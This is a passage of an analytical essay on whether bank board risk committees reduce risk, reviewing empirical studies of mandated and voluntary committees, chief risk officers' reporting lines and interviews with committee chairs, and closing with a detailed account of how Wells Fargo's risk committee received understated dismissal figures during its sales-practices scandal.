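Few banks are that close to the threshold, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues included banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets, using data from 2011 onward. They compared only banks above the threshold that the law had forced to add a risk committee with banks below it that still had none.

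They found no sudden drop. In the 2019 version, average daily volatility was 1.9% both at banks with $6.5 billion to $10 billion in assets and at those with $10 billion to $13.5 billion. The formal estimates of the drop were close to zero.

This test is useful because it does not rely on banks that had chosen a committee years earlier, but its sample is small. The 2019 version had between 69 and 75 yearly observations, many of them repeat observations of the same banks. The largest bank in the comparison could be almost six times the size of the smallest, so the two sides were less alike than the $9.9 billion and $10.1 billion banks in the example.

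### Banks that chose a committee

Stulz and colleagues studied risk committees at publicly traded American banks from 2003 to 2018, including both those that banks set up voluntarily and those they set up under the mandate. In 2003, 20% of the banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. By 2007 the figure was above 45%, and from 2014 it was above 90%. By 2018, 54% of the smaller banks had one, although the law did not require it.

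They first asked which banks had a committee in 2006, before the crisis and the law. These were mostly large banks with a mix of businesses. They measured that mix by how evenly a bank's income was split between interest and other sources. A bank that earned all its income from interest would score 0, an 80–20 split would score 0.4, and an even split would score 1. Banks with thinner capital were also more likely to have a committee.

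This pattern makes sense if boards add a risk committee when they need one. At a bank that mostly makes ordinary loans, the audit committee can already do most of a risk committee's work. A separate committee takes up directors' time, and directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to risk. The benefit is more likely to outweigh these drawbacks at a complicated bank with little capital to absorb losses.

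Some boards may have avoided a committee for worse reasons. In the researchers' fullest model, banks were less likely to have one when more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive. Such directors may be less willing to impose oversight that the chief executive does not want. But the link did not appear in the simpler models, so it is only limited evidence.

Risk committees did not noticeably help banks in the crisis. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had one. After adjusting for size, complexity, capital and several other features, Stulz and colleagues found no significant difference between banks with and without committees in volatility, tail risk, bad loans, stock returns or Sharpe ratios in 2007 and 2008. Banks with committees earned less profit relative to their assets. Missing data left only 77 yearly observations, so the test could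 have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared each one before and after it set up a risk committee. They treated committees set up before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as mandated. They left out banks that already had a committee when first observed, since there was no earlier period to compare.

The mandated committees did not significantly change any measure of risk or performance, including the Sharpe ratio, which should have risen if the committees had replaced bad risks with good ones. However, yearly stock returns vary so much that a small improvement in the ratio would be hard to detect.

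After banks set up risk committees voluntarily, their tail risk was lower, but their volatility was higher and their shareholder returns were lower. The paper's abstract describes the voluntary group as having "lower risk", which leaves out the rise in volatility.

Both findings can be true. The share in the earlier example that lost 3.2% on its one bad day had a volatility of only about 1%. A share that gains or loses 1.5% every day is more volatile, but its worst loss is less than half as large. A committee that prevented large losses while allowing more ordinary risk could produce this pattern, and supervisors might well welcome it.

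The most favourable results concern voluntary committees with more experts. Stulz and colleagues found that banks with such committees had fewer nonperforming loans and higher Sharpe ratios. They counted a member as an expert if the member had served on another company's risk committee, been a chief financial officer or treasurer elsewhere, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. They excluded members who also sat on the audit committee.

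Banks where experts made up half the risk committee had nonperforming loans lower by 0.25% of assets than banks with no experts on the committee. The researchers compare this difference with the 2006 average of 0.5%, which was low because few borrowers were in trouble that year. The difference is half of that average, but just under a quarter of the 1.1% average in Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample, which includes the crisis and its aftermath.

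Expertise did not have the same benefit on the compulsory committees that banks set up in or after 2010 as it had on the voluntary ones. At banks with compulsory committees, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits, which suggests that these banks were taking more risk and earning more from it.

### Why a compulsory committee might change little

Stulz and colleagues had not expected the mandate to lower risk, even if risk committees are useful. Some boards had already considered having one and decided they did not need it. Forcing them to add one would create work without giving them a reason to change their banks' business.

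Other boards may have lacked a committee because a powerful chief executive did not want one. But managers who feel secure in their jobs often take less risk than shareholders would like, so more oversight would not necessarily make these banks safer. Some boards may also not have realised that a committee would help. Once they had better information, some might have cut their risks and others might have decided that they could take more.

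A bank can also choose to set up a risk committee mainly for appearances. Chris Hines and Gary Peters (2015) studied financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

Banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. The increase was about as large at banks that already had risk committees as at those that had to add one. A bank can write more about risk without changing what it does, so the count is weak evidence about whether the new committees had any influence.

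It would be difficult, however, for a bank to maintain a committee that does nothing, because the Fed's rule gives the committee specific tasks and supervisors can read its minutes. In interviews with Stulz and colleagues, committee chairs described active work, though they had an obvious reason to present it well. The committees may have worked hard on procedures that had little influence on how much risk the bank took, so the absence of a measured effect does not show that they merely approved what managers proposed.

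### Could the tests have missed a real benefit?

Only 14 banks were forced to add a committee, so the 2019 study could detect large effects but not small ones. Given the rounded estimates and margins of error, its main test cannot rule out a fall in volatility of up to about a tenth, or up to about a fifth if only committees that met the checkable rules are counted. Vallascas and colleagues found an effect of around 2% for a ten-percentage-point increase in board independence after 2009, and an effect of that size would have been far too small for the 2019 study to detect. The 2024 version added three years of data, but it could not add many banks that were already large and had no committee in 2010.

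The new committees also worked in fairly calm years, since the crisis came before the mandate and the data end in 2018. If a committee's main benefit is to prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen once in twenty years, eight calm years will provide very little evidence of it. Studies of voluntary committees in 2007 and 2008 partly fill this gap. They found no benefit, but those committees did not have to follow the Fed's rule.

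Wishnick notes that Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse's American business both had committees under the mandate before they collapsed or needed rescue in 2023. In 2021, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion after lending to a single wealthy investor's firm. When the Fed penalised its new owner, UBS, in 2023, it cited a failure to correct breaches of Credit Suisse's own risk controls. These cases show that a compulsory committee can fail badly, but not how often other committees prevented a loss, because there is no public record of losses that never happened.

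Most of the measures also depend on share prices, which gave little warning of the danger in mortgage securities before the crisis. A committee that made a bank sell such assets early might have no visible effect on the bank's volatility until years later. Nonperforming loans do not depend on share prices, but they appear late, and many risks do not involve loans. The derivatives measure adds up the face value of a bank's contracts, even when one contract cancels out the risk of another.

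Other reforms also make it hard to isolate the effect of risk committees. Dodd-Frank introduced stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in a severe recession, and limits on trading with the bank's own money. Regulators were raising capital requirements at the same time. Many of these rules were stricter for larger banks, and the banks that had chosen to have a risk committee in 2006 were mostly large. If the other rules reduced risk more at those banks, they could have hidden a benefit at the banks that were only then adding a committee. Comparing banks near $10 billion in assets reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some of the stress-test rules began at the same threshold.

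The mandate may also have improved existing committees. A bank that already had one might have had to appoint an independent chair, hold more meetings or let the CRO report to the committee directly. If the mandate made both groups of banks safer by the same amount, difference-in-differences would give an estimate of zero. The test measures the effect of adding a committee compared with already having one, not the effect of the whole reform.

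Because of these weaknesses, the studies can't rule out a small benefit, or one that appears only in a crisis. A large, general reduction in risk is unlikely, because two teams looked for one using different methods and several measures, and apart from the default estimates they found no consistent evidence of safer banks.

### Whether voluntary committees work or careful banks choose them

The better results at banks that voluntarily set up risk committees with expert members may again reflect selection. Boards that had already decided to be more careful may have both appointed experts and avoided bad loans.

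Stulz and colleagues compared each bank with its own past, so a culture that had always been cautious cannot explain the result, though a change in strategy could. Suppose a new chief executive arrives in 2006, creates a committee of experts and stops lending to property developers. The bank would later have fewer bad loans than similar banks even if the committee never influenced a loan. The data would look the same if the committee had persuaded a reluctant chief executive to stop that lending.

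The division between the groups is also rough. Some banks that set up a committee in 2008 or 2009 may have done so because supervisors were pressing them or because they expected new rules, and some that set one up in 2012 may have wanted it anyway. More than half of the smaller banks had a committee by 2018 though the law didn't require one, so at least a few of the larger banks in the mandated group would probably have added one too. Stulz and colleagues acknowledge that banks could choose when to comply before the deadline.

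The contrast with mandated committees has three possible explanations. Committees may have no effect, and careful banks may be the ones that choose them. Committees may help only when the board wants to use them. Or they may help only at complicated banks, which were the most likely to have set them up before the law. Under all three explanations, a legislature would gain little by requiring the remaining banks to have a committee. But a board that wants better oversight would have good reason to create an expert committee only if the committee itself makes a difference, and these studies cannot establish that it does.

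## How information reaches outside directors

Directors on a risk committee learn about the bank mostly from its staff, and senior managers have a large say in what the staff send them. Information dependence means that overseers get most of their knowledge of a company from the managers they oversee. Even when a law requires the committee to meet every quarter, its members can discuss only what they have been told. This may be one reason compulsory committees had so little measurable effect, though the studies of the mandate did not test it.

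### From a loan officer to the board

Suppose a loan officer at the hypothetical bank hears in early March that a company renting most of an office building will move out in the autumn. The bank has lent the building's owner $40 million. The owner has not missed a payment, so the bank's records correctly list the loan as sound. Five people or groups have to pass the news on before the risk committee hears it.

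1. The loan officer tells the head of property lending. An officer who arranged the loan may prefer to wait, because the tenant could still change its mind and a bad loan reflects on whoever made it.
2. The head of property lending tells the risk staff. The monthly form has a column for missed payments but none for departing tenants, so the loan goes in as sound and the explanation drops out.
3. The risk staff tell the CRO. They add this loan to several hundred others, and $40 million is less than 3% of a $1.5 billion portfolio. If ten other officers have heard similar news about their own buildings, the total does not show it.
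4. The CRO tells a committee of senior managers. The heads of the businesses may dispute the estimate, and the CRO, who needs their cooperation every month, may agree to milder wording.
5. The managers' staff write the papers for the board. They cut a long report to a page and finish it weeks before the meeting. Someone can also delete figures from a draft, as happened at Wells Fargo.

Most of these losses of information involve no dishonesty. Directors cannot read every loan file, so somebody has to summarise them. But the people who choose what to leave out are often the people whose work the directors are judging.

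The chance of losing information also grows with each step. If five people or groups each pass on an important fact nine times in ten, and their failures are unrelated, the fact reaches the committee only 59% of the time. Letting the CRO go straight to the committee removes one step and raises the figure to 66%. Keeping the original five-step route and adding a separate, equally reliable one, such as internal audit, would raise it to 83%. In practice, the routes are seldom fully separate, because auditors start from many of the same records. Failures also aren't random, since people are least likely to pass on facts that could cost them a bonus.

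Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on a failure much like the one in the third step. Before the crisis, senior managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages on their firms' own books. They did not realise that their firms had further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities, because nobody at the top had combined the information.

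Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee should examine the risk in each business as well as the bank-wide figures, because a total within the board's limit can hide one business taking more risk than the board wants. If managers resist questions about individual businesses, directors have reason to suspect the figures are unreliable.

### Why managers may tell a tougher board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyses boards whose directors both advise managers and monitor them. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also closer monitoring. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so the chief executive may tell them less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management is sometimes the best choice.

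This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than their model. A manager wants to keep growing a business but knows it has a problem. If the manager tells the board, the board's advice is worth 2 to the manager, but there is a 50% chance that the board will interfere by shrinking the business, which would leave the manager worse off by 10. Telling the board is therefore worth 2 − (0.5 × 10) = −3 on average. Hiding the problem is worth 0, because a board that does not know about it can neither advise nor interfere, so the manager hides it.

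Now suppose the board has a 50% chance of finding out anyway. If it does, it interferes half the time, as before, and the manager loses another 2 for concealing the problem. Hiding then yields −0.5 × (5 + 2) = −3.5. Sharing still yields −3, so the manager now prefers to share.

The board in the second case is just as tough as in the first, but it learns about the problem because it has another source of information. How good that source needs to be depends on how tough the board is.

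| Chance that an informed board interferes | What sharing yields | Chance of discovery above which the manager shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | −3 | 43% |
| 100% | −8 | 67% |

A board that interferes only 20% of the time needs almost no source of information besides the manager, because the manager's gain from its advice equals the expected loss from its interference. A board that always interferes will hear about the problem from the manager only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of discovering it without the manager's help. If lawmakers make directors tougher but leave their sources of information unchanged, the directors may know less.

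The illustration has managers tell directors either everything or nothing, a choice managers rarely face in practice. They can also report a problem late or put it on page 90 of the board papers. The illustration also assumes that directors infer nothing when managers report no problems. If managers hid every problem, sensible directors would become suspicious of a quarter with no reported problems. But at a bank with thousands of loans, directors can infer very little from the fact that a particular loan isn't mentioned in their papers.

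The example also treats management as a single person. A CRO usually gains less from a business's growth than the head of that business does, and may be more willing to report a problem in it. This is the main reason to give the CRO a separate reporting line to the board.

A theory by Fluck and Khanna (2008) seems to suggest the opposite. As Stulz and colleagues describe it, a board that does not gather information for itself may prompt managers to share more, and could monitor better if it uses what they share. This may be true of managers who need the board's help or approval and have little to fear from its questions, but it is less plausible for managers who expect the board to shrink their business once it learns the facts.

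In a 2010 study, the economists Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found that outside directors improved a company's performance when information about it was easy to get and worsened it when information was hard to get. Information about a large bank with many kinds of trading and lending is probably hard to get. If so, replacing an executive with an outsider removes a director who knows the business and adds one who will take a long time to learn it. Along with the possible effect of selling new shares, this would help explain why banks with more independent boards did no better in 2008.

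### Banks with stronger risk officers

A chief risk officer (CRO) can make a board less dependent on management for information only if business heads have to answer the CRO's questions. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore tried to measure risk officers' standing within their banks.

One study covered 72 listed companies that were among the 100 largest American bank holding companies at the end of 2007. Together they held 78% of the assets in the US banking system. The researchers used annual reports and other filings to give each bank a yearly score, the risk management index, for 1994 to 2009. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer (CRO) overseeing risk across the whole company, how important the CRO was within the company, and how well the board oversaw risk. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid,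 2012) reports that an earlier version of the index combined five measures. One was whether the CRO belonged to the bank's top executive team, and others measured the CRO's power within that team.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of nonperforming loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better stock returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. In a 2010 draft covering 74 companies, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that high scorers in 2006 had less exposure to private-label mortgage securities, which carry no guarantee from a federal mortgage agency. This finding is especially useful because those securities caused much of the damage, and because the finding does not depend on investors having noticed the danger.

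The link also held outside the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a bank with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank only with itself in other years. Higher scores also went with higher profits relative to assets, but with better stock returns only in 2007 and 2008, so investors may have placed little value on strong risk controls until the crisis.

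These findings are more favourable than anything in the studies of compulsory committees, but the selection problem applies to them too and could distort the results in either direction. Scores were higher at banks with thinner capital, larger derivatives businesses and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatile share prices. Such banks would normally be riskier, which would hide some of the benefit of a strong risk officer. But a cautious culture could produce both high scores and low risk, which would exaggerate the benefit.

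Ellul and Yerramilli looked for such lasting habits in how banks responded to the 1998 Russian financial crisis. Banks with high tail risk that year had lower scores than other banks from 1999 to 2009. Their scores also did not rise any faster, which would have been a sign that they had learned from the crisis and strengthened their controls. This suggests that some banks have an aggressive culture that persists after a crisis and keeps their risk staff weak.

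Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting habits like these, but not for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. For example, a bank that has just lost money might cut its risks and promote its CRO in the same year. The researchers tried two further statistical methods and concluded that such changes were unlikely to explain the whole result, though they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

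Even if strong risk officers make banks safer, they may not do it by informing the board. A powerful chief risk officer (CRO) can stop a trade without any director hearing of it. The index combines the CRO's position inside management with the quality of the board's oversight, so the main results do not show how much each contributed. The results support strong risk staff more clearly than they support outside directors.

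A risk officer's pay is another sign of their standing. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues that measured the risk manager's share of the total pay of a lender's five best-paid executives. Lenders where that share was larger had lower default rates on the mortgages they made. The selection problem applies here too.

A bank can hire a chief risk officer (CRO) without giving the CRO much power. The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after they hired CROs. Banks can use derivatives to reduce risk or to add to it, so the finding does not by itself show that these banks became more dangerous. Some may also have hired a CRO because they already planned to trade more. But the finding is a reason not to treat the appointment as evidence of restraint. Traders may feel freer to take risks once someone else is responsible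 for monitoring them, and managers may be more comfortable buying a complicated contract if a CRO can measure its risk.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Before the crisis, according to Aebi and colleagues, most banks had no chief risk officer (CRO), only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. In a 2010 draft of their study, they cite a survey of 500 senior managers who worked on risk at leading banks around the world. Of these, 76% felt that colleagues still saw risk management as a support function, and 45% thought their boards lacked experience of it.

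Aebi and colleagues examined whether a CRO's place in the organisation affected how banks performed in the crisis. They collected data on 372 American banks at the end of 2006 and followed their shares from July 2007 to December 2008. About 13% of the banks had a CRO on the top executive team. Their shares lost 38% on average, almost exactly as much as the other banks' shares. After adjusting for differences between the banks, the researchers still found no significant link between stock returns and having either a CRO on that team or a risk committee.

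The CRO's reporting line seemed to matter more. For 85 mostly larger banks, Aebi and colleagues could determine whether the CRO reported directly to the board or to the chief executive. Banks where the CRO reported to the board had significantly better stock returns and profits in the crisis, while those where the CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the rest. The researchers suggest that chief executives want growth, which can conflict with a CRO's job of limiting the risks taken to achieve it.

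This fits the theory well, but it rests on very few banks. The CRO reported directly to the board at only seven of the 85 banks, and to the chief executive at only six. The other 72 either had no CRO or had filings that gave a different reporting line or none. One or two unusual banks could strongly affect the results for a group of seven.

Losses in 2008 cannot have caused a reporting line that existed in 2006. But a board that insisted on hearing from its CRO directly may have been more attentive in other ways. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for many features of the banks and their boards, but they say they had no reliable statistical method of adjusting for differences they could not observe.

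The Fed's rule has since moved large American banks towards the arrangement that did well, by making their CROs report to the risk committee as well as the chief executive. The 2006 data cannot show whether a CRO with two bosses behaves more like the seven or the six. The answer may depend on who can remove the CRO, because a CRO whom the chief executive cannot remove alone can bring the committee bad news at less personal risk. Stulz and colleagues describe committee charters from January 2020 in the 2021 working version of their paper. Bank of America's committee approved the CRO's appointment and removal. At Huntington Bancshares, a regional bank, the committee appointed and removed the chief risk executive and approved the executive's pay.

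### What committee chairs told researchers

Share prices and filings cannot show what a CRO and a director tell each other, so Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees at listed American financial firms in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The interviews lasted 132 minutes on average. The researchers promised not to identify the chairs or their firms, and they let the chairs check a draft of the paper for identifying details.

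All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact at the firm named the CRO, and 15 of them spoke with the CRO both in person and by phone. None described a chief executive who blocked their access to the risk staff. In the working version, one chair recalled that a former chief executive had resisted setting up a risk committee.

Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees actively monitored managers rather than merely approving their proposals. They point to chairs who sought out information without going through the chief executive, instead of waiting for committee papers. That is a fair reading of the chairs' accounts. But the CRO is also a manager, and depends on the same loan officers and business heads as everyone else. A chair who calls the CRO directly therefore avoids only the last two of the five steps in the earlier example.

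In the working version, one chair recommended checking what senior people said by meeting staff one level below the head of a department, asking them the same questions and seeing whether the answers matched. It is unclear how many committees do this. The researchers had two AI language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, search the 14 bank transcripts for evidence on whether directors spoke to the CRO's staff without the CRO or chief executive. One model found clear evidence either way in six transcripts, and the other in eight. On average, 65% of those transcripts, or only four or five banks, showed that directors did.

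The chairs put great weight on a good relationship with the CRO. One explained that as the relationship improves, surprises "end up being communicated early". This is the exchange Adams and Ferreira describe, in which a friendlier overseer hears more. A friendly overseer may also ask fewer hard questions, but the chairs did not find this much of a problem. On average, they rated the difficulty of remaining sceptical at 2 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult).

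They also reported little conflict. When asked how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy, they answered 1.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. In the working version, some chairs put this down to capable managers and to conversations before the meeting. If managers change a proposal because they expect the committee to object, the committee has influenced them without open disagreement. But a committee that trusts whatever it receives would also report little disagreement. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to compare early drafts with the proposals the committee approved, or ask for examples of decisions that changed, as Stanton suggested examiners do with CROs.

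### Regulators as a burden and a source

The bank chairs estimated that their committees spent an average of 53.7% of meeting time on regulatory matters. Much of that time went to preparing for inspections or dealing with their results, and some committees spent a lot of time on stress tests. Stulz and colleagues argue that these tasks limit the committees' monitoring.

The chairs were divided. In the working version, one complained that regulators directed attention to less risky areas than the committee would have chosen. Another, at a large bank, said that very little of the work was box-ticking and that the issues were important. Stress tests are a regulatory matter, but a risk committee ought to discuss their results anyway. The 53.7% figure therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, the time that regulatory matters took from other work.

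It is also unclear whether committees lacked time to discuss new or developing issues. In one language model's assessment, 38% of the transcripts with clear evidence indicated that committees had enough time, while in the other's, 75% did. The transcripts are too few and the two assessments too different to settle the question, and the researchers also call this evidence unclear. From their own reading of the transcripts, they concluded that the burden varied widely and was heaviest at banks subject to stress tests.

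Directors can also learn from regulators about problems that managers have played down, because examiners can demand a bank's records and compare the bank with its competitors. At most of the banks for which there is clear evidence, the committee chair met regulators without the chief executive. In the earlier illustration, information from regulators raises the chance that directors will discover the problem, which gives managers a reason to report it first. Some of the time that committees spend on regulation may therefore make them better informed.

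### How far to trust the interviews

The researchers interviewed chairs at 19 of the 203 firms on their initial list. Chairs who take the job seriously are probably more willing to spend two hours discussing it, so the sample may make committees look more active than they usually are. Anonymity would have made it easier for chairs to admit a weakness, but few people describe their own committee as a formality. The researchers did not interview chief risk officers, who could have said what they chose not to tell the committees.

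More candid chairs would solve only part of the problem. In the working version, the 19 chairs rated their confidence that their committees had the right information at an average of 4.4 out of 5. A director can judge whether the papers were clear and whether the chief risk officer answered the questions, but would have had no reason to give a lower score because of an important fact that managers had left out without the director knowing.

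## A committee that asked and was given incomplete numbers: Wells Fargo

A risk committee can seldom find out what managers left out of its papers. Wells Fargo is an exception, because lawyers later searched more than 35 million documents and conducted 100 interviews to establish what its managers had known. In May 2015, managers told the bank's risk committee that an investigation into improper sales had led to 230 dismissals. The bank's investigators had counted more than 2,500 people who were dismissed or resigned over such conduct in 2013 and 2014.

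The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors approved. Four of them oversaw the investigation, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling carried it out.

### Sales targets and a risk officer inside the business

The misconduct took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran Wells Fargo's branches. Its leaders set yearly targets for selling checking accounts, credit cards and other products. People in the division called these targets "50/50 plans", because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Frequent rankings showed which branches and managers were behind, and many employees feared they would lose their jobs if they missed a target. Some employees opened accounts without the customer's permission.

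The share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put little or no money roughly doubled, from about 10% in 2005 to more than 20% by 2012. Customers can have many reasons for not using an account, but the trend suggested that staff were selling accounts people did not want. Unlike a count of dismissals, this measure did not depend on how hard the bank looked for wrongdoing.

Wells Fargo gave the heads of its businesses a lot of freedom, under the motto "run it like you own it". Each business had its own risk staff, who answered mainly to the head of that business. Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank, and Claudia Russ Anderson was its senior risk officer. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for the whole bank, depended on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew about the division. He had little authority over it and could only try to persuade Tolstedt to act.

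The chief executive, John Stumpf, also chaired the board. He had championed the sales culture, admired Tolstedt and tended to blame misconduct on a few bad employees.

### Buried in the audit committee's papers

The board created its risk committee in 2011 and filled it with the chairs of its other standing committees. Until 2014, managers did not raise concerns about sales misconduct in any of the papers they sent to the risk committee. The full board also received a quarterly report on the bank's largest risks. The February 2013 report listed 17 large risks and four emerging ones, but not sales misconduct.

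The audit committee had seen references to the problem since at least 2002, but they were easy to miss. Internal audit's quarterly report ran 50 to 150 pages and grouped sales cases with embezzlement, false expense claims and other staff offences. Another report counted the bank's suspicious activity filings. As of 2009, it sorted them into 21 categories, with sales cases under "False Statement". A careful reader could have learned that some employees were cheating, but would have struggled to tell how many.

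Poor filing explains some of this, but Russ Anderson also tried to soften what the audit committee received. In 2012 she complained that a draft report to the committee made a rise in suspicious activity filings look much worse than it was. That July, Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, forwarded her complaint to senior audit staff and others. He warned them of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters" and wrote that her objections were often "a classic case of minimizing the negative information". The auditors did not follow up, and one said he had assumed Bacon was dealing with it.

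### A newspaper article and a year of reassurance

On December 21, 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on improper sales at Wells Fargo branches. Enrique Hernandez, the chair of the risk committee, told Loughlin to involve his department and keep the committee informed. In February 2014, sales practices first appeared on the committee's list of 19 noteworthy risks. Managers rated the risk High and expected it to grow over the next year.

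The committee soon raised the right question. In April 2014, Loughlin told Tolstedt that its members wanted to know whether "the pressure of cross sell goals cause bad behavior". Cross-selling, which means persuading existing customers to buy more products, was central to the bank's strategy. But Tolstedt missed the meeting because she had jury duty. The directors' chronology first records her presenting to the committee on the subject in April 2015.

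Meanwhile, Loughlin's department, the Community Bank and the human resources department told directors that the situation was improving. In February 2015, managers lowered the rating from High to Medium. The same month, internal audit reported that its reviews of sales practices had found nothing significant. Loughlin and the head of human resources told the board's pay committee that sales misconduct did not require it to reduce anyone's pay for 2014.

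The yearly totals were less reassuring. The bank's investigators counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations over sales violations in the Community Bank in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, a rise of about 5%. Consultants working for Shearman & Sterling later found that these departures peaked in the last quarter of 2013 and then fell, so there may have been some real improvement. But a director who had seen the totals could have asked why a problem over which almost 1,300 people lost their jobs in a year was rated only a medium risk.

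When Tolstedt finally appeared in April 2015, she reported that 93% of branches had acceptable sales quality and that ethics hotline complaints about it had fallen 10% in 2014. She blamed the remaining problems on individual employees. The committee found her presentation superficial and too optimistic, and Hernandez told Loughlin Tolstedt should come back.

### May 2015: how the figure disappeared

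The next presentation came sooner than anyone had planned, because Los Angeles took the bank to court.

1. On May 4, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo over sales practices in the city.
2. On May 7, Hernandez told Loughlin to arrange a presentation on the allegations and on the bank's relevant policies. He also told Stumpf that it should cover the broader context, not just the lawsuit.
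3. Stumpf read the Community Bank's draft and asked for more. He wanted the number and percentage of employees dismissed for sales violations, the number of improper accounts, and an explanation of how the bank had made up for any harm to customers.
4. A revised draft put the dismissals at about 1% of employees in the regional bank, the branch network, in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer asked what the figure was based on.
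5. Managers from the Community Bank discussed the question on a call with the bank's lawyers, and the figure came out of the draft. The head of Internal Investigations had defended the data and supplied the counts of 1,229 and 1,293.
6. On May 19, the committee heard the presentation, which gave the number of dismissals as 230.

The call participants interviewed by Shearman & Sterling all said they did not remember discussing the figure or why it was removed. The directors concluded from the emails that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable. She was still questioning it after the call.

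The figure of 230 was an accurate count of dismissals from a single investigation, which began in Southern California and later covered branches elsewhere. About 70% of the dismissals were for changing customers' phone numbers, mainly to disrupt the bank's calls to check on service. The other 30% were for making it look as though customers had put money into new accounts.

The investigators looked only for employees who had changed at least 50 phone numbers in three months. The investigation would not have included an employee dismissed after a customer complained about an unwanted credit card. The 230 dismissals were about 9% of the 2,522 departures that Internal Investigations had counted over the two years.

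Tolstedt and the company's lawyers told the committee that the cause was deliberate misconduct by employees, not the sales targets, and that the bank's controls had worked. The directors left thinking that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California. Stumpf had asked for the fuller numbers, but he did not attend and so did not notice that they were missing.

The correct totals reached the board in pieces over the next sixteen months.

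| Date | Who received the figure | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Risk committee | 230 | Dismissals after one investigation in 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 and 960 | All departures over sales violations in the Community Bank in 2014 and in 2015 |
| July 2016 | Audit committee | 483 | The same, for the first five months of 2016 |
| September 2016 | Full board | About 5,300 | Dismissals over sales violations from January 2011 to early March 2016 |

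The 2014 count in the audit committee's papers is slightly higher than the 1,293 that Internal Investigations had reported a year earlier, but both numbers exceed 230 by more than 1,000.

### Doubts, budgets and a dinner

In response to the May presentation, Hernandez challenged the threshold of 50 phone numbers, and other committee members criticised the Community Bank for taking so long to find out whether customers had lost money. The full board devoted most of its October meeting to sales practices. The consulting firm Accenture reported on the division, and directors discussed hiring the accountants PwC to measure the harm to customers. Tolstedt presented again, and Hernandez again thought she was playing down the problem.

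However, the directors' chronology does not record anyone pressing for the missing total after May. In February 2016, most of a year later, board members still believed it was around 230. By then Hernandez thought Tolstedt was misleading the board on purpose. That gave him a strong reason to check her figures with someone else, and Internal Investigations had the total.

In November 2015, the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance had also told the audit committee that sales cases made up about a quarter of the bank's internal investigations, and that investigators were confirming fraud or a breach of policy in 75% of the sales cases. Those percentages suggested a large problem, but without the number of cases, nobody could work out how many employees were involved.

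The directors were more willing to spend money on the risk department, and supported an extra $60 million for it in 2014. The number of people monitoring risk across the bank grew by 16% in 2015, to more than 10,000, and the department's budget was due to rise by another 15.9% in 2016. But Wells Fargo did not move the 4,100 risk employees in its businesses into the central department until 2016, so before then many of the people monitoring risk answered to the managers they were monitoring.

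In December 2015, Hernandez and Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director, met Stumpf for dinner in Washington. They told him that Tolstedt could no longer lead the Community Bank effectively. They were right, but the board did not insist on replacing her. Tim Sloan, who had become Tolstedt's supervisor the month before, wanted six months to assess her, and most directors thought that was reasonable. In February 2016, Stumpf asked the board's pay committee to treat Tolstedt like the other senior executives when it set their pay for 2015. Several members objected, but he persisted and the committee agreed. She left the division at the end of July, more than seven months after the dinner.

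Events in 2016 give some reason to doubt that the board would have acted much sooner if it had known the real number. In May 2016, the audit committee received accurate totals for 2014 and 2015, after its members had asked for more involvement from the ethics office. The risk committee was made up of the chairs of the other committees, so at least one of its members should have seen those totals, but the chronology records no reaction to them.

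There are possible excuses. The same paper showed that departures had fallen by about 30% in a year, Sloan was already assessing Tolstedt, and the bank was negotiating with the authorities. But three times, the bank responded more strongly only after pressure from outside. Sales practices received a High rating after the newspaper article and regained it after the lawsuit, and the bank ended its sales goals after the September settlements with the City Attorney and two federal regulators, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

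### When directors investigate their own board

Much of this account comes from people with a stake in it. Sanger chaired the four-director panel that oversaw the investigation, and Hernandez was a member. Both had warned Stumpf over dinner, so they oversaw a report that describes their own warning. The board had also asked the panel to advise on shareholders' demands for lawsuits on the company's behalf, which can include claims against its own directors. An account in which managers misled the board was useful to those directors, since courts are generally reluctant to hold directors liable for problems they did not know about.

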